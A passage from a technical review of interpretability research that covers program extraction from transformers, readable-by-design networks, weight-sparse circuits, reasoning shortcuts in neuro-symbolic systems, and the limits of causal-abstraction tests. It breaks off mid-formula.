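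The researchers defend the normalization assumption by saying that it tends to hold for models that generalize, which are the ones expected to contain short programs. This is true for most of their models, but five exceptions among 14 formal languages are too many to ignore. A better argument is that when they pruned the failed models with layer normalization intact, most still needed a dense set of connections to match the original models' predictions. A dense network could still run a simple program redundantly, but this result makes a short hidden program less likely.

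Huang and colleagues also say they never claimed the method would work on every model. In their conference slides, they limit it to generalizing models "that actually internally implement RASP algorithms". This is a reasonable warning to users, but it makes the broader claim hard to test, because a failure can't show that the method missed a program if every failure counts as a sign that the model has none.

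The successes are more convincing, but they are limited to models with at most four layers, each performing a single task on a string of symbols. None of these models takes a table as input or has to infer from a question which operations to perform. A program extracted from Neural Enquirer would have to interpret the question as well as filter rows and find maxima, and nobody knows how long it would be. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program, because it also has to store grammar and knowledge of the world. But it might contain short subprograms, such as induction heads, which they mention. These find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next, just as their program for copying strings without repeats does. The filter heads in Llama-70B are another plausible candidate, since they work much like select.

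### Other ways to get from a network to code

Michaud, Liao and colleagues extracted programs from recurrent networks in *Opening the AI black box* (2024). A recurrent network stores all the information it carries from one step to the next in a single state vector, so its natural symbolic counterpart is a finite state machine, a list of states with rules for moving between them. Their method, MIPS, turns the network into a finite state machine by converting its state vectors into integers. It then searches for a Boolean or integer formula that reproduces the machine's rules, and outputs Python code.

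Parity shows that a task can have a very short program for one kind of network and no known program for another. A finite state machine needs only two states to compute it, "even so far" and "odd so far", and switches between them at every 1. A transformer has no state that it updates token by token, and nobody knows a RASP-L program for parity.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks that recurrent networks can learn. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, solved 30 and failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Newer language models would presumably write more of these programs correctly, but that would not reveal what a trained network does. The MIPS score is not directly comparable with the results for transformers, because Michaud and colleagues counted solved tasks, while Huang and colleagues measured agreement with the network.

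Earlier attempts to decompile transformers mostly used networks built from known programs. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a RASP program into transformer weights. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* proposes compiling random RASP programs to produce many pairs of programs and weights, then learning the reverse translation from those pairs. Compiled transformers differ from trained ones in ways that could make them easier to decompile. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that compiled transformers use only hard attention, which selects positions outright instead of weighting them, and often have more layers than they need. Other researchers constrain the transformer during training so that its weights correspond to a program.

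Networks with known programs could still show how often Huang and colleagues' method misses a program. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* lists one collection of 121 RASP programs and another of 86 with compiled transformers, and uses a technique that gives compiled transformers weights distributed like those of trained ones. The method's failures on ordinary transformers would be much stronger evidence of "non-program-like mechanisms" if it nearly always succeeded on these networks, but weak evidence if it failed on many of them.

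## Training networks under constraints that make them readable

Researchers can extract a program from an ordinary transformer only if training happens to produce a short one. They can also restrict a network before training so that whatever it learns has a readable form. Mou and colleagues' symbolic executor, for example, is restricted to operators written for tables. The more general designs below restrict a network's variables, attention or weights, and the network learns its operations during training.

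### Transformers that print as code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained transformers that convert directly into Python. Each component writes its output to a separate slot as a new named variable instead of adding it to a shared vector, leaving earlier variables unchanged.

An attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. It maps each possible query to exactly one key, so a query of 3 might match only a key of 5. The head then copies the value from the nearest matching position, or from the start of the text if nothing matches. A second type of head counts the matching positions. Each feedforward network is a lookup table with two inputs.

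In one small task, the model reads a string like "a1b2b2a" and must output the number that followed the final letter when it appeared earlier, in this case 1. This amounts to a lookup in a table with a column of letters and a column of numbers. The trained program uses two attention heads. The first copies the previous token to each position, which labels the "1" with an "a". The second finds the position labeled "a" and copies the token there. This program made no mistakes on the test set.

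During training, the model mixes the discrete options, as Neural Programmer does, using these weights:

wᵢ = exp((sᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp((sₖ + gₖ)/τ)

Here s is an option's learned score, g is random noise that makes the model try different options, and τ is the temperature. Without the noise, scores of 2 and 1 give the first option a weight of 0.58 at a temperature of 3 and practically 1 at 0.01. Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01 during training, then kept only the highest-scoring option for each choice. Neural Programmer also goes from weighting several options to choosing one, but it switches abruptly.

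The Python program computes exactly the same function as the final discrete network, so its faithfulness needs no testing. The program may still be wrong, or too complicated for anyone to understand.

### Long programs and hidden mistakes

Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks with inputs of at most 8 tokens, or 16 for the bracket tasks. They measured the share of output tokens that were correct. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained new models on the same tasks and also measured how often the whole output was correct. Both groups reported results from the best of many models.

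| Task | Friedman: tokens right | Friedman: lines of code | Lee: tokens right | Lee: whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count each symbol's occurrences | 100.00% | 160 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Sort | 99.83% | 635 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Reverse | 99.79% | 713 | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Check brackets, one type | 99.30% | 892 | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Check brackets, two types | 99.09% | 733 | 99.35% | 95.75% |
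| Count the symbols that are equally frequent | 98.40% | 423 | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.69% | 666 | 82.89% | 16.45% |

The line counts are for programs that an automatic procedure had already shortened. The bracket program with 892 lines originally had 9,975.

These programs are much longer than they need to be. Weiss and colleagues wrote a RASP program for sorting that needs two layers and one attention head, but the best learned sorter uses three layers with eight heads each. Friedman and colleagues examined a smaller sorter of about 300 lines and found a set of heuristics. For example, one head attends to a 1 when filling early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones. If there is a 1, the program raises the score for outputting 1 near the beginning. Each rule is easy to read, but the program sorts by adding up the scores from many rules, and no single line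 describes sorting.

The final classifier adds up the components' contributions using ordinary real-valued weights. Lee and colleagues show how this can go wrong when a program ranks the symbols in 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4. The program returned 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1, even though one of its heads correctly counted four 4s. For the second position of the answer, 3 scored 15.89 and 4 scored 15.80 before this count was included. The count lowered the score for 3 by 8.58 and the score for 4 by only 1.45, so 4 won. A reader can check that the head counts correctly, but would have trouble explaining why the count should affect the scores this way. The researchers explained particular errors in the program, which has 96 attention and feedforward components and over 2,000 lines, but did not recover the whole ranking procedure.

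Readable code was more useful for the counting task. One program had a perfect test score but failed on seven 4s in a row. It counted seven but output six, because seven had never been an answer in training and the classifier had no label for it. A formal checker found this input, which a random test set is unlikely to contain, and the code showed what had gone wrong. The researchers added training examples with larger counts and trained five new models. All five were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of one to seven values drawn from six symbols.

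Such proofs of correctness are feasible only for very small inputs. On the task of counting equally frequent symbols, the checker took about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven. For length eight, it had not finished after eight hours, so the researchers instead ran the program on every input of that length.

### Why training misses the simple program

The restrictions do little harm on some tasks. For finding the names of people, places and organizations in news sentences, Friedman and colleagues' program reached an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer trained on the same data. But on algorithmic tasks with 16 symbols and inputs of up to 16 tokens, their programs fell behind the standard transformer by more than 50 percentage points in the worst case.

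Friedman and colleagues mainly blame training, since they could write a perfect program within the restrictions for many of these tasks. In a test on reversing strings, a two-layer model trained from scratch got about 24% of tokens right. When they set the attention heads' inputs and rules by hand and trained the rest, it got about 95% right. The model could evidently represent a good solution, but gradient descent seldom found the attention rules it needed.

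The restrictions also make some operations awkward to express. A head that can match only one key value to each query value can't easily select all the numbers smaller than a given number, which is what less_than does in Mou and colleagues' symbolic executor. In preliminary experiments, Friedman and colleagues allowed several key values per query value. Accuracy was similar, but they found the programs harder to understand.

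Accuracy also falls when the mixtures become discrete choices. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs on addition, the model with mixtures peaked at 90.5% accuracy, but the program extracted at that point got 14.2% of the answers right. Continuing to lower the temperature gave the model time to adapt, but it still ended at 56.1%. In counting equally frequent symbols, five models with different random seeds all exceeded 99.89% while they could still mix options, but only one kept a perfect score to the end. A network can therefore depend on the mixtures themselves, in which case no nearby program reproduces its behavior.

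Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to reduce these losses with a smoother transition to discrete choices and more flexible attention. On counting equally frequent symbols, accuracy rose from 66.8% for their run of the original method to 91.8%, though Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.4% with the original method. On ranking by frequency, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.8%. Lee and colleagues' own version of the new method averaged 65.0% of tokens right on the ranking task, against 81.8% for the original. Their version may differ from the published one in ways that matter, but the improvement clearly isn't easy to reproduce.

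Lai-Dang and colleagues also report shorter programs, including one for classifying questions by topic that shrank from 5,520 lines to 827. They count active rules as lines, so these figures aren't comparable with the line counts in the table above. The new attention heads can also blend a discrete rule with continuous scores, and when they do, the number of rules is a less complete measure of how hard a program is to read.

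If a network doesn't learn the right discrete states in training, researchers can supply labels for them. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) does this by training a network with discrete states on the steps of classical algorithms. In a graph search, for instance, the labels could specify which nodes the algorithm has visited after each step. The states are then readable because training rewarded the network for matching the labels, just as Neural Enquirer's attention is readable after training with column labels. Without the labels, the states would still be discrete, but the network might not use any particular state to mean "visited", and a person would have to work out what each one meant.

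### Formulas instead of lookup tables

Lookup tables are poorly suited to arithmetic because they need an entry for every combination of inputs. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary numbers as variables. Each attention head copies a number from a single position, and each small feedforward network combines two numbers into one. After training, the researchers test whether a head always copies from a fixed distance back or always picks the highest or lowest value within a window. For each feedforward network, they search for a short formula that fits its inputs and outputs.

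The raw result can be ugly. For the task of deciding whether two neighboring bits differ, the main line of code is

V3 = ((V1 − 0.41) × ((V0 − 0.41) × 3.57)) − 0.61

where V0 is the current bit and V1 the previous one. Combined with the output weights and simplified, the program becomes x + y − 2xy. This is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ.

The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers, compared with 21 for MIPS, Michaud and colleagues' method for recurrent networks. The new method also gave accurate formulas on five tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS can't handle. The new method's lowest accuracy was 2%, on a task about motion in a magnetic field. The researchers had left out tasks whose rule has no short formula in the operators they used, so the success rate applies to problems that suit the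 method.

Unlike Friedman and colleagues' programs, these have to be checked against the network on inputs outside the sample used to fit their formulas.

In one experiment, the architecture determined which program the model learned. For the larger of two neighboring numbers, it normally computed

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. When Zhang and colleagues removed the feedforward networks, an attention head picked out the larger number and copied it. Both programs are right and readable. If a constrained model's program resembles a person's, the constraint may therefore be the reason, and the task may allow other programs that are just as good.

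### Networks with very few connections

Another approach keeps the standard components but removes most of the connections between them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers to predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix, by absolute value, to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations, so the researchers expected each neuron to have a simpler role.

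The parts of this design aren't labeled as variables or operations, so a person still has to find and interpret the circuit, the part of the network that does a task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and individual input or output channels) that kept the error below a target. They froze every other node at its average value over the training data. The size of the circuit is the number of nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

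The comparison used a sparse model and a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. At any given error on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Their size is less persuasive evidence of readability than their contents, because the difference comes partly from how size is measured. The search removes nodes but the score counts weights, and in a dense model nearly all the possible connections between the remaining nodes are nonzero.

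The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. In table-query terms, the head selects a row and reads a value.

Another circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One head copies the name "current" to the token where the code assigns the value. A later head attends to the token labeled "current" and copies the type from it. This is essentially the program that Friedman and colleagues' model learned for letters and numbers, although this network's design didn't require it to use named variables. The researchers are less certain of this circuit than of the one for quotation marks.

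A third circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and another checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. If the model works this way, a long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close only one bracket. This happened in tests, even with the rest of the network intact, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Huang and colleagues' bracket program avoids this problem by using the start marker's share as a unit.

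Successful predictions like this are strong evidence that a circuit is faithful. The researchers also removed only the circuits' nodes, which badly damaged performance. However, they acknowledge that the circuits fail a stricter test that sets the supposedly irrelevant nodes to their values on other inputs instead of their averages. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

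Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. For a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. But the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones.

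They therefore also tried to explain a dense model using a sparse one, which they trained together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal states. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. The same experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

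### How many of the remaining weights make sense

The circuits don't show how readable a sparse model is as a whole. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied this by testing random nonzero weights from the feedforward layers. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to describe those places with a short Python function. One such function might return true for words like "shouted" and "called". They then restored the weight only where the function returned true, and computed

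recovery = 1 − (loss with partial restoration − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it in the described places leaves an increase of only 0.0002. The recovery is then 0.8. For a weight to count as interpretable, the recovery had to be at least 0.75, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover at most 0.25. The function also could not be true for more than half of the text. The strictest results required the description to hold up reliably on ten new samples of text:

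| Model | Interpretable share of nonzero weights |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture, and sparsity makes a clear difference there. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models failed the test. Some of those weights have too little effect to measure, and about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. A description also specifies only when a weight matters, so one still has to trace the circuit to learn what the weight contributes in those places.

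### Query executors for knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as a link from London to the Thames. Because many links are missing, an executor has to predict some of them while it answers a query. The executor's design determines what we can see between the steps.

Take the two-step query "Which rivers flow through cities that have hosted the Summer Olympics?" One kind of model computes a score for every entity after each step. With invented scores and only three cities, the calculation could look like this:

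| City | Hosted the Games | River | City is on the river | Score of the river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.9 | Thames | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Paris | 0.8 | Seine | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Madrid | 0.1 | Manzanares | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The second column is the intermediate result. It works like the symbolic executor's list of selected rows, with degrees in place of 1s and 0s, so it shows which cities the model selected in the first step. If the Manzanares ranked highest, a reader could check whether the model had wrongly given Madrid a high degree as a host of the Games or had made its mistake in the second step.

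One version of CQD, the method in *Complex Query Answering with Neural Link Predictors* (2020), works this way, keeping only the best candidates after each step. The other searches for a vector to represent the city, and this vector need not belong to any actual city. GNN-QE, a 2022 model, also passes a weighted set of entities from step to step.

Query2Box, from 2020, represents the intermediate result as a box in a space where every entity is a point. To find the rivers of the host cities, the first step should produce a box around the cities, and the second should move and resize it to surround their rivers. The box's coordinates have no names, so one can read it only by listing the entities inside it. That list can include wrong entities, because a box that contains London and Paris also contains any entity whose point lies between theirs.

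A named score is readable by construction, but it may be wrong. CQD trains only on single links and combines their scores to answer longer queries. *Adapting Neural Link Predictors for Data-Efficient Complex Query Answering* (2023) points out that these scores may not be calibrated to be combined. If the model gives higher scores to all rivers than to all cities, for example, a 0.9 for a river doesn't mean the same as a 0.9 for a city. Adjusting the scores raised the mean reciprocal rank, averaged over three datasets, from the previous best of 34.4 to 35.1. This measure is 100 if the right answer always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.

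That measure covers only final answers, and the evidence for CQD's intermediate answers is a qualitative analysis of examples. Measuring how often the list of cities is right would require scoring it against the true list, as Subramanian and colleagues did for the modules in their networks.

Final answers are a poor test of whether a model follows each step of a query. Gregucci and colleagues found that many benchmark queries reduce to easier ones. For example, a two-step query from the Games to London to the Thames becomes a one-step query if the graph already contains the link between the Games and London. A model may also do well without following the query closely. One can find likely answers by loosening a query's conditions and searching the existing links, and according to *Counting Still Counts* (2025), nobody had systematically examined whether neural methods do better than that.

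## What theory says about training signals and tests

Whether a model queries a graph or a table, a good score on its final answers does not show how it found them. Theorists have made this problem precise by asking when correct answers in training force the intermediate steps to have their intended meaning, and when passing a test of one interpretation of the trained network rules out the others.

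### Right rules, wrong symbols

A spurious program reaches the right answer by the wrong steps. A model can also run the right program on variables that don't mean what their names suggest. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). They study systems in which a neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a few named concepts, and a fixed rule computes the label from them. These systems are trained only to get the label right.

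In one driving example, a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still makes the car stop at the right times. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may drive through red lights in an emergency.

The smallest example has two hidden bits, and the label is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Suppose the network reports both bits the wrong way round:

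| True bits | Correct label | Reported bits | Label from the reported bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Every label is still correct. The training loss depends only on the labels, so this network has the same loss as one that reports the true bits. More data can't help, because the table already contains every possible input. By contrast, a reordered table was enough to expose the spurious program for the question about the latest Olympic Games.

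### Counting the shortcuts

Let g be the true concepts, α the network's map from true concepts to reported ones, and β the rule. The map fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g that occurs there. One of the fitting maps is the correct one, which leaves g unchanged. The others are shortcuts.

If the data include every combination and the network can learn any map, the number of fitting maps is

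∏ n_y^(n_y)

where n_y is the number of combinations with label y, and the product runs over all labels. The formula holds because each of the n_y combinations can turn into any of the n_y without changing the label. For two-bit XOR, each label has two combinations, so 2² × 2² = 16 of the 256 possible maps fit, and 15 of these are shortcuts. With three bits, 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps fit. For the sum of two digits from 0 to 9, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸.

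The count assumes that the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. It also covers only maps that give a single output, but a network can divide its probability among several fitting maps. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) explain in their overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, that for many common kinds of rule layer, such mixtures are not a concern when the number of shortcuts is zero.

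A count of possible shortcuts doesn't show which map training will find. In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system on three-bit XOR until they had 30 nearly perfect models of each kind. All 90 had learned a shortcut, as one would expect if training were equally likely to find any of the 65,536 maps that fit. On sums of handwritten digits, between 82.9% and 100% of models learned a shortcut, even though the training data covered every pair of digits.

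Researchers can look for shortcuts before training a network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules and treats the search for them as a constraint problem. In its example, four network outputs should stand for four digits, and the only constraints are sums. Two of the digits can swap without violating any constraint.

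### What removes shortcuts

Architectural separation is the easiest remedy for shortcuts when the input has natural parts. If the same small network reads each bit by itself, it can only keep the bit, flip it, or always report 0 or always 1. For two-bit XOR, only keeping and flipping fit the labels, so a single shortcut remains. With three bits, flipping fails too, because three flips reverse the XOR. In the 2023 experiments, this separation reduced the share of models with shortcuts to zero for both three-bit XOR and digit sums. The bits need to share one network, because if each of the three had its own, two networks could flip their bits and leave the XOR unchanged.

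Neural Enquirer has some of this separation, since it uses the same weights for every cell and, within an executor, for every row.

Richer labels also help. These are the numbers of fitting maps for two bits, including the correct one:

| Label | Network reads both bits together | Same network reads each bit by itself |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 16 | 2 |
| Or | 27 | 1 |
| Sum | 4 | 1 |
| Twice the first bit plus the second | 1 | 1 |

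More maps fit "or" than any other label because "or" has the same value for three of the four combinations. The last label has a different value for each combination, so it determines both bits. In this sense, a query that returns a table cell gives a richer training signal than one that returns yes or no.

Another remedy is to train on several tasks that use the same concepts. Marconato and colleagues tried this with images of three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. A network that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4 still gets the correct sums, which are 1, 2 and 4. But its products would be 0, 1 and 0 instead of 0, 0 and 3. After training on sums alone, the F1 score for recognizing the digits was practically 0 out of 100 in all three kinds of system. After training on products alone it was between 38 and 78, and after training on both it was at least 98.

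The added task has to be suitable. In an example from Marconato and colleagues' overview, asking whether the first digit is larger than the second rules out one shortcut for sums but leaves another. Similarly, only some of Gupta and colleagues' question pairings brought the output of `find` much closer to the annotations.

Labels for the concepts themselves directly reduce the number of fitting maps. If labels fix k_y of the combinations with label y, the factor for that label falls from n_y^(n_y) to n_y^(n_y − k_y). For two-bit XOR, labelling the combination 0, 0 halves the number of fitting maps to 8, and labelling one combination for each value of the XOR reduces it to 4. With separation, a label for a single bit is enough to rule out the flip, but without it, ruling out every shortcut can require labels for nearly all combinations, which soon becomes impractical. The column labels for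 Neural Enquirer are of this kind, since they fix part of what each step means.

Training can also require a second network to reconstruct the input from the reported concepts. This stops the first network from merging different combinations of concepts, but it doesn't prevent the flip, because the flip loses no information.

### When a unique solution isn't enough

Gaps in the training data bring shortcuts back. In another experiment, Marconato and colleagues used only 16 of the 100 digit pairs and never mixed even and odd digits. The sums of even digits were 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. A network can read 0, 2 and 4 as 1, 3 and 5, and 6 and 8 as 5 and 7, without changing any of the four sums. Two of the three kinds of system scored above 98 on the sums and below 1 on the digits, even though they processed each digit separately.

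In theory, labels for the digits 4 and 9 should have eliminated every shortcut in this case, but the systems' F1 scores for digits were still only 0.1, 0.2 and 21.5 with these labels. Adding a term that encouraged the systems to use all ten digits raised the scores to 88.0, 98.6 and 41.5. Gradient descent may therefore fail to reach the correct concepts even when the theory establishes that they are the only perfect solution.

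The labels can also reduce accuracy. On real driving scenes, concept labels raised the F1 score for concepts from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered the score for the car's actions from 71.4 to 68.2.

### When the network learns the rule as well

A distributed executor doesn't come with a fixed rule, so training must produce both the intermediate states and the operations on them. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case.

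Some of the earlier shortcuts are harmless if the learned concepts have no names, because a person then has to name them after training. A network that uses 0 for "selected row" and 1 for "unselected row" is as readable as one that does the reverse, as long as its later steps use the same coding. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore count an interpretation as correct if each learned concept matches one true concept after a reversible relabelling, and the learned rule undoes the relabelling. By this definition, the network that flips both bits has learned XOR correctly.

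However, a network that learns its own rule can also go wrong in new ways. Suppose it has to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training pairs are even-even, odd-odd or odd-even, but never even-odd. The network could replace both the digits and the addition with something simpler, by reducing each digit to 0 if even and 1 if odd, then subtracting the second from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1, which is correct for all the training pairs. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1 instead of 1.

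Bortolotti and colleagues found in experiments that remedies that work with a fixed rule often fail when the network also learns the rule. This is a reason to be especially careful about distributed executors, because correct answers give even less assurance about an executor's steps than about the concepts in a system whose rule is known.

### A score for causal claims

Patching can test what a trained network does, whatever its training signal was. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines exactly what such a test should establish. It treats both the network and the program as causal models, which are sets of variables with a mechanism that computes each one from others. An alignment assigns part of the network to each variable in the program. Roughly, the program is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the program and making the matching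 change in the network always lead to matching results. The program is much simpler than the network, just as a few large-scale variables can describe the weather without tracking every small one.

The usual change is an interchange intervention, which patches values from a source input into a run on a base input, in both the network and the program. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of cases in which the two outputs agree:

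IIA = (1/n) Σ [N(b; Z ← Z(s)) = P(b; V ← V(s))]

N is the network, P the program, b the base input and s the source input. V is a variable in P, and Z is the part of N aligned with V. The arrow means "takes the value it has on s". Each bracket equals 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over n pairs of inputs.

Take the question about the duration of the game with the largest host country, and let V be the row that argmax(Area) selects. This is Beijing's row, from which select_value(Duration) reads 25. Suppose somebody thinks that certain vectors in a network hold V, and tests this with four source questions about the same table. The network's answers here are invented:

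| Source question | V on the source | Program's answer after the swap | Network's answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which city hosted the earliest game? | Sydney | 30 | 30 |
| Which city hosted the shortest game? | Athens | 20 | 20 |
| Which city hosted the latest game? | Rio de Janeiro | 40 | 40 |
| Which city's country has an area of 300? | London | 35 | 25 |

Three of the four match, so the IIA is 0.75. The last result might mean that the network stores the row differently when the question names a value.

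The score depends on which source questions the researcher picks. If a source question also selected Beijing's row, the program would still answer 25, and so would a network in which the swap had no effect. If the source questions selected the five rows equally often, vectors that played no role would score 0.2.

A network may also spread a program variable V over many neurons that hold other information. The researcher then applies a reversible map φ to the hidden state, swaps some of the resulting coordinates with those from another input, and converts back with φ⁻¹. Researchers usually make φ linear and use gradient descent to find a map with high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies this approach to Alpaca, a language model.

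### Several explanations with perfect scores

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated whether such tests single out one explanation. They trained networks on logical functions and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR perfectly.

The researchers first took two candidate algorithms and checked every subset of neurons for a perfect match with each algorithm's intermediate variables. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, each in several different places in the network.

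Starting from the network, researchers found many circuits that each computed XOR without error on their own. They could also read the neurons of a single circuit as logic gates in several ways, all consistent with the activations.

To see why this matters, consider two ways to compute XOR from bits a and b. One is "a or b, but not both". The other is "a without b, or b without a". Their intermediate values are different:

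| a, b | a or b | a and b | a without b | b without a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some readings of a network differ only in their labels, which is harmless. For example, a neuron that is high for every input except 0, 0 can stand for "a or b", or for "neither" if we swap the labels and adjust the next gate. But no swap of 0s and 1s turns the columns of the first method into those of the second, so if a network passes the test for both methods, the test doesn't show which one it uses.

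The scores were already perfect, so a stricter threshold wouldn't have helped. But passing is unusually easy in this setting, because two bits give only 16 pairs of base and source inputs, and each output has only two possible values. A wrong program would have many more chances to fail on a table query that can return any of 100 cells. The result shows that a perfect IIA doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, but it doesn't show how often two very different programs would both pass on a realistic query task.

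Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. But two incompatible programs with perfect scores are a problem for someone asking whether the network executes a particular program.

### Maps that do the computing

The map φ creates a further difficulty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any reversible map, then under fairly weak assumptions every network aligns perfectly with every algorithm for the task.

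Two of their assumptions help explain this. The first is that different inputs produce different hidden states, so the state contains all the information in the question and the table. The second is, roughly, that every output can be produced by some hidden state. An unrestricted φ could then recover the question and table from the state, compute argmax(Area) itself and return Beijing's row as one of its coordinates. After the researcher swaps in Sydney's row, φ⁻¹ could return a state from which the network happens to output 30. The test would succeed completely even though φ had executed the query.

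Sutter and colleagues show that this also happens in practice. They used a task in which a language model completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". With a nonlinear map, language models with random weights reached an IIA of 100%, although they were untrained and so could not have learned the algorithm. The smallest trained models in the Pythia family also aligned with the algorithm, although they can't do the task. On a different task, untrained networks reached more than 80%.

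The proof doesn't apply to linear maps, which are too simple to do the computing themselves. But evidence is growing that networks encode some information nonlinearly, so a linear or otherwise restricted map may miss a real mechanism. The paper's title calls this a dilemma because an unrestricted map finds a mechanism everywhere, and there is no principled way to decide how much to restrict it.

This criticism applies much more strongly to experiments that train a large neural network as their map than to the filter-head experiments. Those copied query vectors directly, so there was no map φ that could have done the filtering. Training a mask to choose the heads left some freedom to find a good result, but the same heads also worked for conditions outside that search.

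### Making the tests harder to pass

An untrained network is a good control for a learned map. If the map scores 95% on a trained network and 94% on one with random weights, the 95% is almost no evidence of what the network learned in training. Sutter and colleagues also found that as the Pythia models trained, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. Reporting the IIA for maps of increasing complexity would therefore be more informative than reporting it for just one.

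Testing on new inputs can catch a flexible map that has memorized the right swaps for the pairs used to fit it, because such a map should fail on new tables and questions. But a map that has learned to compute argmax by itself could still pass, so the comparison with an untrained network is still needed.

How the new inputs differ from the old ones also matters. In the example with odd and even digits, the shortcut would show up on a single pair of the missing kind but never on more pairs of the same three kinds.

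Researchers can check the method by applying it to networks whose program they already know. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* does this with the task of deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. The researchers wrote six RASP programs, four that sort the numbers and two that count them. They compiled each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it, with different weights and architectures but the same program. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy could not distinguish the programs.

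They then tested a way to tell whether two networks run the same program without knowing what it is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. If networks A and B run the same program, a variant of A should on average be no closer to A than B is. The method measures closeness by how well a linear map converts one network's internal states into the other's. Each round makes two comparisons, one starting from A and one from B, and adds a point whenever a network's own variant is at least as close as the other network. After n rounds with s points, the score is

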